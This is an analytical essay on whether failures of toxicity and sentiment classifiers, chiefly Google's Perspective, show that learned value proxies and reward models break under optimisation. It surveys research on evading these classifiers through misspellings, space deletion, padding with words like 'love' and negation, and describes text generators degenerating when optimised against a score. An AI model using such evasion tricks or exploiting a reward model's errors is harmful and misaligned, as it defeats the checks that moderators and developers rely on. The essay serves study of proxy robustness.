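# Toxicity Classifiers as Evidence about the Fragility of Learned Values

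## What is the argument from toxicity classifiers to fragile values?

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how rude or abusive readers are likely to find it. A sentiment classifier scores how positive or negative a text is. Websites use toxicity classifiers to sort comments, and AI companies have used them to filter training data and grade chatbots. They are easy to fool, and misspelling an insult is sometimes enough.

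The failures of toxicity classifiers matter outside comment moderation because a toxicity score is a small example of a learned stand-in for what people care about, and AI developers now build such stand-ins on a much larger scale. If a toxicity classifier fails as soon as somebody tries to fool it, the larger systems may fail too, with worse results.

### How a scorer works

To build a scorer, researchers collect texts, have people label them, and fit a model that predicts the labels. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe this process in *Ex Machina*. They wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which were too many for people to read, so they paid crowdworkers to label 115,737 of them, with about ten people judging each comment. Because only about 1% of a random sample were attacks, too few to train a model on, they added comments by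 users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. About 17% of those comments were attacks.

Their best model was a small neural network whose only input was which short sequences of characters a comment contained, with nothing from the rest of the conversation. They trained it to match the crowdworkers' labels as closely as possible.

The meaning of the classifier's output depends on how the researchers turn ten opinions into one label. If seven out of ten people call a comment an attack, the label can be 0.7 or be rounded up to 1. A model trained on the fractions predicts what share of readers would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on the rounded labels predicts the chance that a majority would. Wulczyn and colleagues got better results with the fractions, and their classifier did about as well as the pooled judgement of three crowdworkers.

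Sentiment scorers are often trained without crowdworkers, because a review usually comes with a star rating that can serve as the label. In both cases the score is a prediction about human labels. Nothing in the training refers to why people dislike insults or enjoy films, and the model can learn any pattern in the text that helps predict the labels.

### Perspective

Perspective is the best-known toxicity scorer. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017. Reviews were mixed, and MIT Technology Review (2017) called its early results erratic. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it will probably drive people out of the conversation. Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes separately.

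A website sends Perspective a string of text, gets a score back and decides how to use it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) explains that a site may warn commenters before they post, put the worst comments at the top of a moderator's queue, or publish low-scoring comments with no human review. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

Developers later began using Perspective on language models too. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it to test how readily their models produce toxic text. Developers also ran it over training data and removed text that scored badly. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it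 to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29. In these uses the score is a target, or close to one, rather than a hint for a moderator.

Perspective's toxicity scores can be far too high when read as probabilities, which is how Jigsaw encouraged people to read them. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party page of notes from Jigsaw's documentation, three to ten raters tag each training comment and the label is the share who called it toxic, so a score of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten readers would object. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, checked this on 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK election, each read by five trained annotators. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that the majority found the tweet toxic. One likely reason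 is that, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and very few real conversations have such a high share.

Poor calibration of this kind is a nuisance for social scientists, but it is weak evidence for fragility. In the same sample, Perspective ranked the tweets well, scoring a toxic tweet above a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. A search for the highest-scoring text depends only on the ranking, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the result. The failures that matter here are errors in the ranking.

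Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and mentions falling demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help with comparisons, but after the closure nobody will be able to edit a sentence and see how Perspective scores the new version.

### From scorers to reward models

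Modern AI systems rely on reward models, which are similar to these scorers but larger. Building one usually starts with pretraining, in which a model trains on a large body of general text before being fitted to a particular task. Perspective adopted this approach too. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that was first trained to restore missing stretches of text, drawn from web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and then trained on 38 million labelled records. The version that Jigsaw put into service in December 2021, for ten new languages, had about 268 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model that is often much larger. People compare pairs of answers, and training raises the score of the answer they prefer. In the standard form, the predicted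 chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers with high scores, so the chatbot can raise its scores by exploiting any mistake in the reward model.

### What it would mean for values to be fragile

The phrase goes back to *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless a detailed and reliable copy of human values shaped it. In the best-known example, a mind has nearly all of our values but lacks boredom, the wish not to repeat ourselves. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether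 any discovery or friend exists. Each mind lacks one of our many values, and the result is close to worthless by our standards. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would have this result, but does not claim this of every value.

More generally, value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation. The word "extreme" matters because a small difference in values may not affect any choice until the options are wide enough. Suppose two planners agree about everything, except that one wants to maximise total wellbeing and the other average wellbeing. While the population stays fixed, they rank every policy the same way. Once they can choose how many people exist, the first may choose a vast population of lives barely worth living, which will appal the second.

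A milder view is that the trouble lies mostly in writing the values down. A contributor to the forum discussion *On the fragility of values* argued that a fully specified set of human values is reasonably robust, so an AI that maximised those values plus some unrelated goal would probably still produce a good world. If fragility does enter when values are defined, learned scorers are a sensible place to look for it, since learning from labels is now one of the main ways to give a machine a definition.

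Discussions of fragile values tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first, value fragility proper, is about values themselves and would be true or false even if nobody had ever trained a scorer. The second, about machine learning, is that a proxy fitted to examples goes wrong when something drives its score to an extreme. The third, about behaviour, is that an AI will drive the score to that extreme rather than settle for a decent score or let people overrule it.

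Experiments on toxicity classifiers bear directly only on the claim about machine learning. Perspective has no goals. A researcher, or a program the researcher wrote, searches for text that fools it, so a successful attack isn't evidence of what an AI would do of its own accord. The experiments also don't show that small errors are enough to ruin an outcome. A classifier that gives a death threat a low toxicity score because of one misspelling may have learned toxicity very poorly, whereas value fragility is a thesis about values that are almost right.

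The claim about machine learning has an earlier form in economics, Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so picking a high M partly means picking lucky noise. If G and the noise follow bell curves of equal spread, an option ten points above average on M will on average be only five points above average on G, but a higher M still brings a higher G. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and adversarial Goodhart when somebody with other aims games the proxy, as a troll does with a comment filter. The pessimistic argument relies mostly on extremal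 Goodhart, in which people learned the link between M and G from ordinary cases, and selection for high M leads to cases where the link no longer holds. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve has this problem, because it can keep rising long after the curve has turned down.

### The argument in premises

What follows is a reconstruction, and no particular author should be held to its wording.

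1. Toxicity and sentiment scorers are learned value proxies, meaning learned scores that people use in place of something they care about.
2. These scorers break when something optimises against them.
3. Other learned value proxies, including reward models, resemble them in whatever makes them break.
4. So other learned value proxies will break under optimisation too.

Premise 1 is mostly fair, though somewhat stretched. The people who run a website want good discussion. Jigsaw replaced that goal with comments unlikely to drive people away, then with raters' labels, then with a model's predictions of those labels. Each step can lose part of the original goal. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which fits poorly with a definition that ties toxicity to leaving. A scorer could therefore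 be a poor guide to good discussion because the labels were flawed, however well the model had learned them. Sentiment fits the premise less well, since nobody values positive reviews for their own sake. A sentiment score becomes a value proxy only when somebody starts rewarding text for being cheerful. Jigsaw also advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation, let alone as a training target.

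Many experiments support Premise 2, at least for some kinds of optimisation. Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw describe deliberate misspelling as a common way to get past toxicity models.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. It is an argument from analogy, and its strength depends on why the scorers fail. Perhaps they fail because they were small, had seen little general text and relied on a narrow set of biased labels. A large pretrained model with better labels might then not share the weakness, and the analogy would fail in the cases where people need it. Or perhaps they fail because any model fitted to a finite set of examples has to extrapolate to all other inputs, and an optimiser will search out the errors. Size and better data would then delay the failure without removing it. Settling which explanation is right takes experiments that vary the size, the pretraining or the labels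 and measure how the failures change. Another demonstration that an old scorer can be fooled does little to settle it.

The conclusion also depends on how much optimization it takes to break the proxy. A proxy that breaks only under a search no real system would carry out is less worrying than one that breaks in the first hour of training.

### Three kinds of pressure

Researchers have optimised against scorers in quite different ways, and calling all of them "optimisation" hides the differences. The most important difference is what each experiment holds fixed.

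An edit attack changes a text without changing its meaning. For example, an attacker might alter the spelling, punctuation or wording of a threat until its high toxicity score drops, while a human reader still sees the same threat. These results are easy to interpret because the correct score has not changed, so a large change in the classifier's score must be a mistake.

Constrained optimisation lets the meaning change but keeps the output close to ordinary text. A text generator earns credit for better scores and pays a price for drifting from its starting point. A common recipe maximises

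average score − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the price. Developers often train chatbots against reward models in this way. The results are harder to read than those of an edit attack, because a better score may be perfectly genuine: the generator may simply have become more polite. To show a failure, experimenters need some independent measure of quality, usually human readers, and they need to find overoptimisation, the stage at which the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

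Unconstrained search means finding the text x with the highest score s(x) among all strings the model accepts, including gibberish. This comes closest to the extreme optimisation in Yudkowsky's essay. But the failures found this way are also the least surprising, because nobody labelled the gibberish and the training data never determined what score it should get.

### How much a finding should count

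A finding can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be weak evidence for it, if the same finding was likely anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and it tells you how far to move:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose we start out 50% confident, or at odds of 1 to 1, that learned value proxies in general, including large ones, break under strong optimisation. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Somebody then fools a small toxicity scorer from 2017 with misspellings. That was perhaps 95% likely if this hypothesis is true, but perhaps 80% likely even if it is false, since a small model with limited training data might well fail for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to 1.19 to 1 and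 our confidence to about 54%.

Suppose that a large reward model, after careful training against known attacks, still gives top scores to answers that people find worthless. Say this result is 90% likely if proxies are fragile and 20% likely if they are not. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, which raises the belief that proxies are fragile from 50% to about 82%. A scorer was fooled in both findings, but the second is much stronger evidence because a robust proxy would probably have passed.

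Weak findings can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would together raise a 50% belief to about 85%. Ten attacks on the same version of Perspective would raise it much less, because once the first has worked, the other nine are likely to work whether or not reward models are fragile.

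## How easily can a toxicity or sentiment score be changed by editing the text?

The usual tricks for changing a score are easiest to follow on a scorer that only adds up word weights. Suppose it starts every comment at −2, adds a weight for each word, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z). "Idiot" has a weight of +3, "not" has −0.2, "love" has −1.5, and every other word has zero. The weights are invented, but training on labelled comments would also give "idiot" a positive weight, because the word appears mostly in insults.

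| Comment | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 |
| You are not an idiot | −2 + 3 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.69 |
| You are an idiiot | −2 | 0.12 |
| You are an idiot love | −2 + 3 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

"Idiiot" has no weight, so the misspelt comment gets the same score as a comment with no insult. Adding "love" anywhere in the comment lowers the total by 1.5, even though the insult is no kinder.

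Negation is harder to repair because no single weight for "not" can account for which word it applies to. Changing the weight to −3 would lower the score of "You are not an idiot" to 0.12, which seems right, but it would also give 0.12 to "You are an idiot, not a genius", which contains the same weighted words. The scorer would need separate weights for a great many combinations such as "not an idiot".

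A lexical shortcut is a classifier's reliance on particular words when the score should depend on the meaning of the whole text. Training produces this shortcut because it works well on ordinary comments. Many of the scorers that researchers attacked in 2017 and 2018 were neural networks that could in principle take word order into account, so it wasn't obvious in advance that they would rely on the shortcut.

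### Misspelt insults

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked Perspective in the month it launched. They took nine sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election from Perspective's website and altered the rude words by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting full stops or spaces. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" in a comment that ended "If you think differently you're an idiot" lowered its score from 84% to 20%. Across the nine comments, scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%.

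The attackers succeeded without access to the model, just by typing in text and looking at the score. A spelling that worked in one comment usually worked in others, so a troll could keep a list of spellings to reuse.

Nine successes out of nine don't give Perspective's failure rate on misspellings, because in this kind of attack somebody keeps trying spellings until one works. Hosseini and colleagues also found that Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words. Anyone worried about a determined troll or an optimiser only needs to know that a working spelling exists. But a scorer that fails on one misspelling in ten has learned more about insults than one that fails on all ten, and nine hand-picked examples can't distinguish the two.

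Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, roughly estimate how often edits lower a score, using 20,705 tweets, most of which Perspective scored as toxic. They deleted each word of a tweet in turn to find the one or two that raised its score most, then swapped two letters in those words. This moved 31% of the tweets out of the top third of Perspective's scale. Deleting all the spaces in a tweet moved 80%. Their headline figure of 86.8%, for a combined attack, includes texts for which Perspective returned no score. Although the paper is dated 2025, it is a class project whose web sources were accessed in 2019, so it describes Perspective as it was around 2019.

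### Six attacks on seven models

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues ran the most thorough of the early tests in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two were the Wikipedia models of Wulczyn and colleagues, which take short sequences of characters as input. The other five take whole words and were trained on tweets. Four of those five are neural networks that process the words in order, using either a CNN+GRU or an LSTM design.

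Each model was tested on six automatic edits. Two changed the words, by swapping a pair of letters near the middle or by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, as in "1d10t". Two changed the boundaries between words, by splitting each word with a space or by deleting every space. The last two added 10 to 50 harmless words after the hateful text. One took them from a list of common English words, and the other took them from non-hateful posts in the model's training data.

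A program applied these edits to all the hateful texts without checking the score. This is a harder test than searching for a spelling that works, and we learn more about the model when an edit succeeds without such a search.

The results are F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the model flags. It ranges from 0, for a model that flags no hateful texts, to 1, for a perfect model. In each pair below, the first number is the score under attack and the second is after retraining against that attack.

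| Edit | Logistic regression, characters (Wikipedia) | Small neural network, characters (Wikipedia) | CNN+GRU, words (tweets A) | CNN+GRU, words (tweets B) | CNN+GRU, words (tweets C) | LSTM, words (tweets B) | Logistic regression, words (tweets A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
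| Digits for letters | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.33 | 0.09 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 0.76 | 0.19 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.63 | 0.42 / 0.64 | 0.18 / 0.44 |
| Spaces deleted | 0.54 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.04 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.18 / 0.70 | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
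| Words from ordinary posts added | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.50 / 0.74 | 0.14 / 0.64 | 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.30 |

Deleting the spaces broke every word-based model, because it turns the whole comment into one long unknown word. The two character-based models held up much better, because a misspelt insult still contains most of the same short character sequences. Splitting words with spaces did not hurt these models, but adding harmless words hurt them about as much as any other edit, lowering both from 0.75 to 0.50 or below.

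Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this last weakness comes from treating the problem as classification. One hateful sentence makes a comment hateful however much pleasant text surrounds it, but a classifier's score reflects the balance of evidence over the whole comment, so enough pleasant text will always outweigh the hateful sentence. They suggest methods that look only for the presence of hateful material, even old-fashioned lists of bad words. Padding would not affect a word list, but the list would still miss misspellings and would flag "You are not an idiot".

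They then combined two of the edits by deleting all the spaces and adding the word "love". All five word-based models dropped to 0.00 or 0.01, and the character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. When they tried this on Perspective with the same nine comments as Hosseini and colleagues, the scores fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective labelled anything under 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. "Youareanidiot love" takes a moment to read, but it is still clearly an insult.

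### How far retraining helped

The second number in each pair shows the effect of adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them with the correct labels. Gröndahl and colleagues used a simpler version, adding an altered copy of each text to the training set.

Retraining worked best when the edit was predictable. Replacing letters with digits follows a fixed rule, and after retraining, six of the seven models came within 0.02 of their original score or beat it. Swapped letters are less predictable, and the models recovered most but not all of what they had lost. When the spaces were deleted, the character-based models recovered completely, but the word-based models didn't recover at all. Retraining can't help a word-based model with this edit, because each run-together comment becomes a single word that wasn't in its training data.

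Retraining against added words reduced the performance of one model, the three-way classifier in the last column, from 0.45 to 0.30. It was also the only model that had resisted added words before retraining. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute both results to its imbalanced training data, in which about three quarters of the tweets were labeled "offensive but not hateful".

This is mostly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a robust scorer, since retraining repaired much of the damage with little effort. But the experiment tested each retrained model on the same kind of edit it had trained on. An attacker who knows about the retraining will look for a different edit, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the models would handle one.

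### What the models had picked up

Gröndahl and colleagues also trained four of the designs on each collection of texts, and the choice of design made little difference. On the Wikipedia comments, all four had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.87, averaged over the hateful and ordinary classes. The largest gap between designs on any collection was 0.07. The networks that could use word order did about as well as logistic regression on character sequences, which can't use order beyond a few letters. Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned something close to short sequences of words. If so, the scorer that adds up word weights is a better guide to how these networks behave than their design would suggest.

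The original models scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on new texts from the collection they had trained on, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on the other collections. The models trained on tweets scored 0.11 to 0.23 on the Wikipedia comments, where a model that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.47. Some of the drop between collections must reflect disagreement about what to label, because one team was collecting personal attacks and another was collecting racism and sexism. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn than a misspelling that evades detection.

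One network seemed much better than the others at distinguishing merely offensive tweets from hateful ones. It correctly classified 89% of the offensive tweets as not hateful, while the others managed between 23% and 40%. Gröndahl and colleagues found that it did so because it didn't recognize many of the words. On average, more than 40% of the words in those tweets were missing from its small vocabulary, and unknown words had been associated with ordinary tweets in its training data.

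The same researchers added a common swear word to harmless sentences and scored them with Perspective. The score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77 and "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. They count these as false alarms, which is fair if the target is hate speech, but Perspective is meant to detect rudeness, and some readers find swearing rude. Even so, "Oh damn!" with the stronger word in place of "damn" scored 0.96, the same as "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron". Few people would say the two are equally likely to make someone leave a discussion, so giving them the same score is a ranking error.

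Finally, they ran a preliminary trial of ULMFiT, a model pretrained on Wikipedia text. It scored 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80 on the three collections of tweets, below the best of the ordinary models at 0.66, 0.84 and 0.86. They don't report how it performed under the attacks, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether pretraining makes a scorer harder to fool.

### Negation

Unlike the edit attack, negation changes a comment's meaning, so the score should change too. When Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" into their nine comments, Perspective's scores fell by only 6 to 15 points. The comment containing "If you think differently you're not an idiot" still scored 73%, down from 84%. The invented scorer behaved similarly, dropping from 0.73 to 0.69.

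In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) inserted "not" in front of the rudest words in comments from two of Jigsaw's published test sets. They counted Perspective as correct if it then scored a comment below 0.5. Its accuracy was 0.003 on both sets, or about one comment out of 382 in one set and 418 in the other.

This number is hard to use because of how the researchers built the sets. They used a profanity filter and Perspective's own scores to determine which words to negate, had a program insert the "not", and counted every resulting comment as non-toxic. They give no rule for choosing the 800 comments, so they may have kept comments on which Perspective was already failing. Even if they didn't, the design makes a very low figure likely, because comments full of high-scoring words start well above 0.5 and a drop of 6 to 15 points will usually leave them above it.

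Some of the comments were also still abusive after the edit. One began "These scumbags need", and the researchers note that it still contained many highly toxic words besides the two they had negated. A high score from Perspective was correct for such a comment, but the test counts that score as an error.

Alexiou and Mertoguno's remedy is a set of rules applied outside the scorer. The rules find the phrase that "not" applies to, replace its score s with 1 − s, and combine the scores of the pieces. The best versions raised accuracy to between 0.82 and 0.87. But the test contains no comments that count as toxic, so a filter that passed everything would have scored 1.0. The study's date is also misleading, because the experiments were probably run around April 2022, when its web references were accessed.

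*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a better check on negation. The researchers interviewed staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases for hate speech models. Five trained annotators read each case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They did not use Perspective's scores to select cases. They tested Perspective's score for attacks on someone's identity, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score.

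Perspective correctly passed only five of the 133 cases of negated hate (3.8%), such as "No [group] deserves to die". Most of the 133 cases insert seven group names into the same templates, so there are only about twenty different sentences, but the result is still very poor. Perspective also passed only 15.6% of the cases in which people quoted hate speech to condemn it. When the hateful statement used negation, as in "[group] lives do not matter", Perspective caught 96.4% of the cases. But it may have been flagging nearly everything that mentioned a group alongside strong language, since it also flagged almost half of the plainly positive statements, such as "I love [group]".

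Misspelling had become a much smaller problem by then. Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of hateful cases with misspellings, missing letters or odd spacing, compared with nearly 99% of the plainest expressions of hatred. Those misspellings came from a fixed list, so an attacker who kept trying new ones would probably have evaded detection more often.

### Sentiment scorers

Sentiment systems from other companies had similar trouble with negation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList and applied it to the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They generated many short sentences from templates and edited real tweets about airlines. The table gives the share of tests each service failed.

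| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate a negative word | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Put the negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Separate the negation from the praise | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a negative phrase, and see whether the score rises | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
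| Swap two neighbouring letters | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a random username or web address | | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

The paper includes these tests because their failure rates were high, so they don't show how the services typically perform. Within these tests, though, all three services did much better when "not" stood right next to the word it negated than when other words came between. A scorer that had learned weights for single words and short phrases would behave this way, because it could give "not poor" its own weight but couldn't connect a "not" to a word at the far end of the sentence.

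Ribeiro and colleagues' letter swaps affected sentiment scorers far less than Hosseini and colleagues' misspellings affected Perspective. The systems and tasks differed, but so did the way the edits were chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues changed letters at random, and most words in a tweet have little effect on its sentiment. Hosseini and colleagues misspelled the insults themselves and kept the spellings that lowered the score. A scorer that handles random typos fairly well can still fail quickly when someone is trying to lower its score.

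A model can score well on a standard test set and still have these problems. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same tests on two pretrained research models, which did better than the commercial services on most tests. Both models correctly classified more than 90% of the film-review sentences with negation in a standard test set, but both failed some of the simple negation tests. Microsoft's team, whose product had been through years of customer complaints and fixes, spent about five hours using the method and found many faults it hadn't known about.

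### Many tests of one changing product

These six papers overlap too much to count as six separate confirmations. Five tested Perspective, and three of them also draw results from the same nine comments. Hosseini and colleagues copied those comments from Perspective's website in 2017, and Gröndahl and colleagues and Alexiou and Mertoguno later reused them.

Jigsaw kept changing Perspective. When Gröndahl and colleagues retested the altered comments from 2017, the one with "idiiot" scored 0.94 instead of 0.20. The nine comments' average score rose from about 0.14 to 0.72, although "st.upid" still lowered one to 0.38. Jigsaw may have trained Perspective on these exact spellings, or it may have found a more general remedy. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or offering any way to request an older version, as Hartmann and colleagues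 point out. In December 2021 Jigsaw moved to a character-level model, partly to deal with misspellings and disguised words. Lees and colleagues report better results against such attacks but describe the work as unfinished.

Perspective's scores for the same text have changed enough to disrupt other people's research. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of about 100,000 text fragments for testing whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Perspective had scored the fragments by September 2020 and rated 21,744 of the prompts as toxic. In February 2023, it rated 11,676 of the same prompts as toxic.

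Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place in the ranking from least to most toxic. One recent method for making language models less toxic had a published toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when its outputs were rescored within months. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. A lower score after using a new method might therefore be due to a less toxic model or only to a newer version of Perspective.

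Findings about Perspective are specific to the month in which it was tested, and some of its failures have little to do with what it learned. Hartmann and colleagues cite work showing that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. An insult after that point would not have affected the score. This is a serious flaw in a comment filter, but it's an engineering limit and isn't evidence about whether a model can learn the concept of toxicity. They also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97, which more plausibly reflects a gap in the training data.

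So many researchers depended on Perspective that its errors may have spread to other systems. In Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 83 papers used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions. Some researchers trained new models on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them. A model trained this way can inherit a lexical shortcut and still pass the test, because Perspective has the same shortcut. If the model later fails in the same way as Perspective, its failure is hardly independent evidence.

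Perspective's failures are also better known partly because Jigsaw gave researchers free access, published training data and reported some of its own model's faults. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the amount of criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse than systems nobody could inspect.

Neither the results of Ribeiro and colleagues nor the tests of the seven rebuilt models depend on Perspective, although those seven models drew on only four collections of text. This makes the evidence for problems with negation stronger than the evidence for problems with misspelling. Perspective mis-scored negated sentences in 2017 and again in 2020. The sentiment services of three companies also mis-scored them. By 2018, Jigsaw had fixed most of the errors caused by the original misspellings, although deleting the spaces and adding "love" still worked.

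## What happens when a text generator is optimised against a toxicity score?

Optimising a text generator against a toxicity score changes everything it writes, whereas an edit attack changes one text at a time. The generator's scores can fall either because it writes fewer insults or because it writes insults that the classifier misses.

### Filtering, sampling and steering

The most indirect way to optimise a generator against a toxicity score is to filter its training data, dropping every document that scores above some threshold. The generator then trains on the remaining documents without further use of the classifier.

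Sampling does not change the generator. A program generates several outputs, scores each, and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score. The optimisation pressure depends on the number of outputs, and choosing the best of four can only select text that the generator was fairly likely to produce anyway.

A developer can also steer the generator while it is writing. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, PPLM, and tested it on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 345 million parameters. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it uses a store of numbers, H, computed from the text so far. PPLM adds a tiny classifier, with about a thousand parameters per attribute, that reads the model's internal states and estimates p(a | x), the probability that text x has attribute a, such as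 being harmless. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to H would raise this probability fastest. It moves H a little in that direction, usually three to ten times, without changing GPT-2's own parameters. It then recalculates the probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process for the token after that.

The method aims to draw text from

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x),

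so a text should be likely if it is both plausible as ordinary writing and likely to have the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering by the classifier alone soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They therefore penalise drift from the original model's probabilities, and they mix the original probabilities back in when choosing each token. PPLM is thus a form of constrained optimisation, and its designers included the constraint because they expected the classifier to fail without it.

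With the constraint in place, PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% on strings of text that other researchers had found to make GPT-2 produce racist output. The results were less clear for one-word prompts: toxic continuations fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". In a separate test on sentiment, steering lowered people's ratings of fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, although generating several steered texts and keeping the best brought the rating back up to 3.29.

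Reinforcement learning changes the generator's parameters to earn better scores. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes using 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score as the reward. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), rewarding GPT-2 for "very positive" text led to phrases such as "highest quality performance performance performance". Even with a penalty for drifting from the original model, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

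### Driving the score down

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google's DeepMind ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They applied filtering, sampling and PPLM to the same generator, separately and together, and then asked people to read the results. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents from which a list of banned words had already removed much of the swearing.

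Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective at three thresholds, training a new generator each time. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and a threshold of 0.05 left only 22%. These thresholds are far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 they give as a sensible range for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. For comparison, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied Perspective to ordinary web text with a threshold of 0.8, which removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of the mentions of people.

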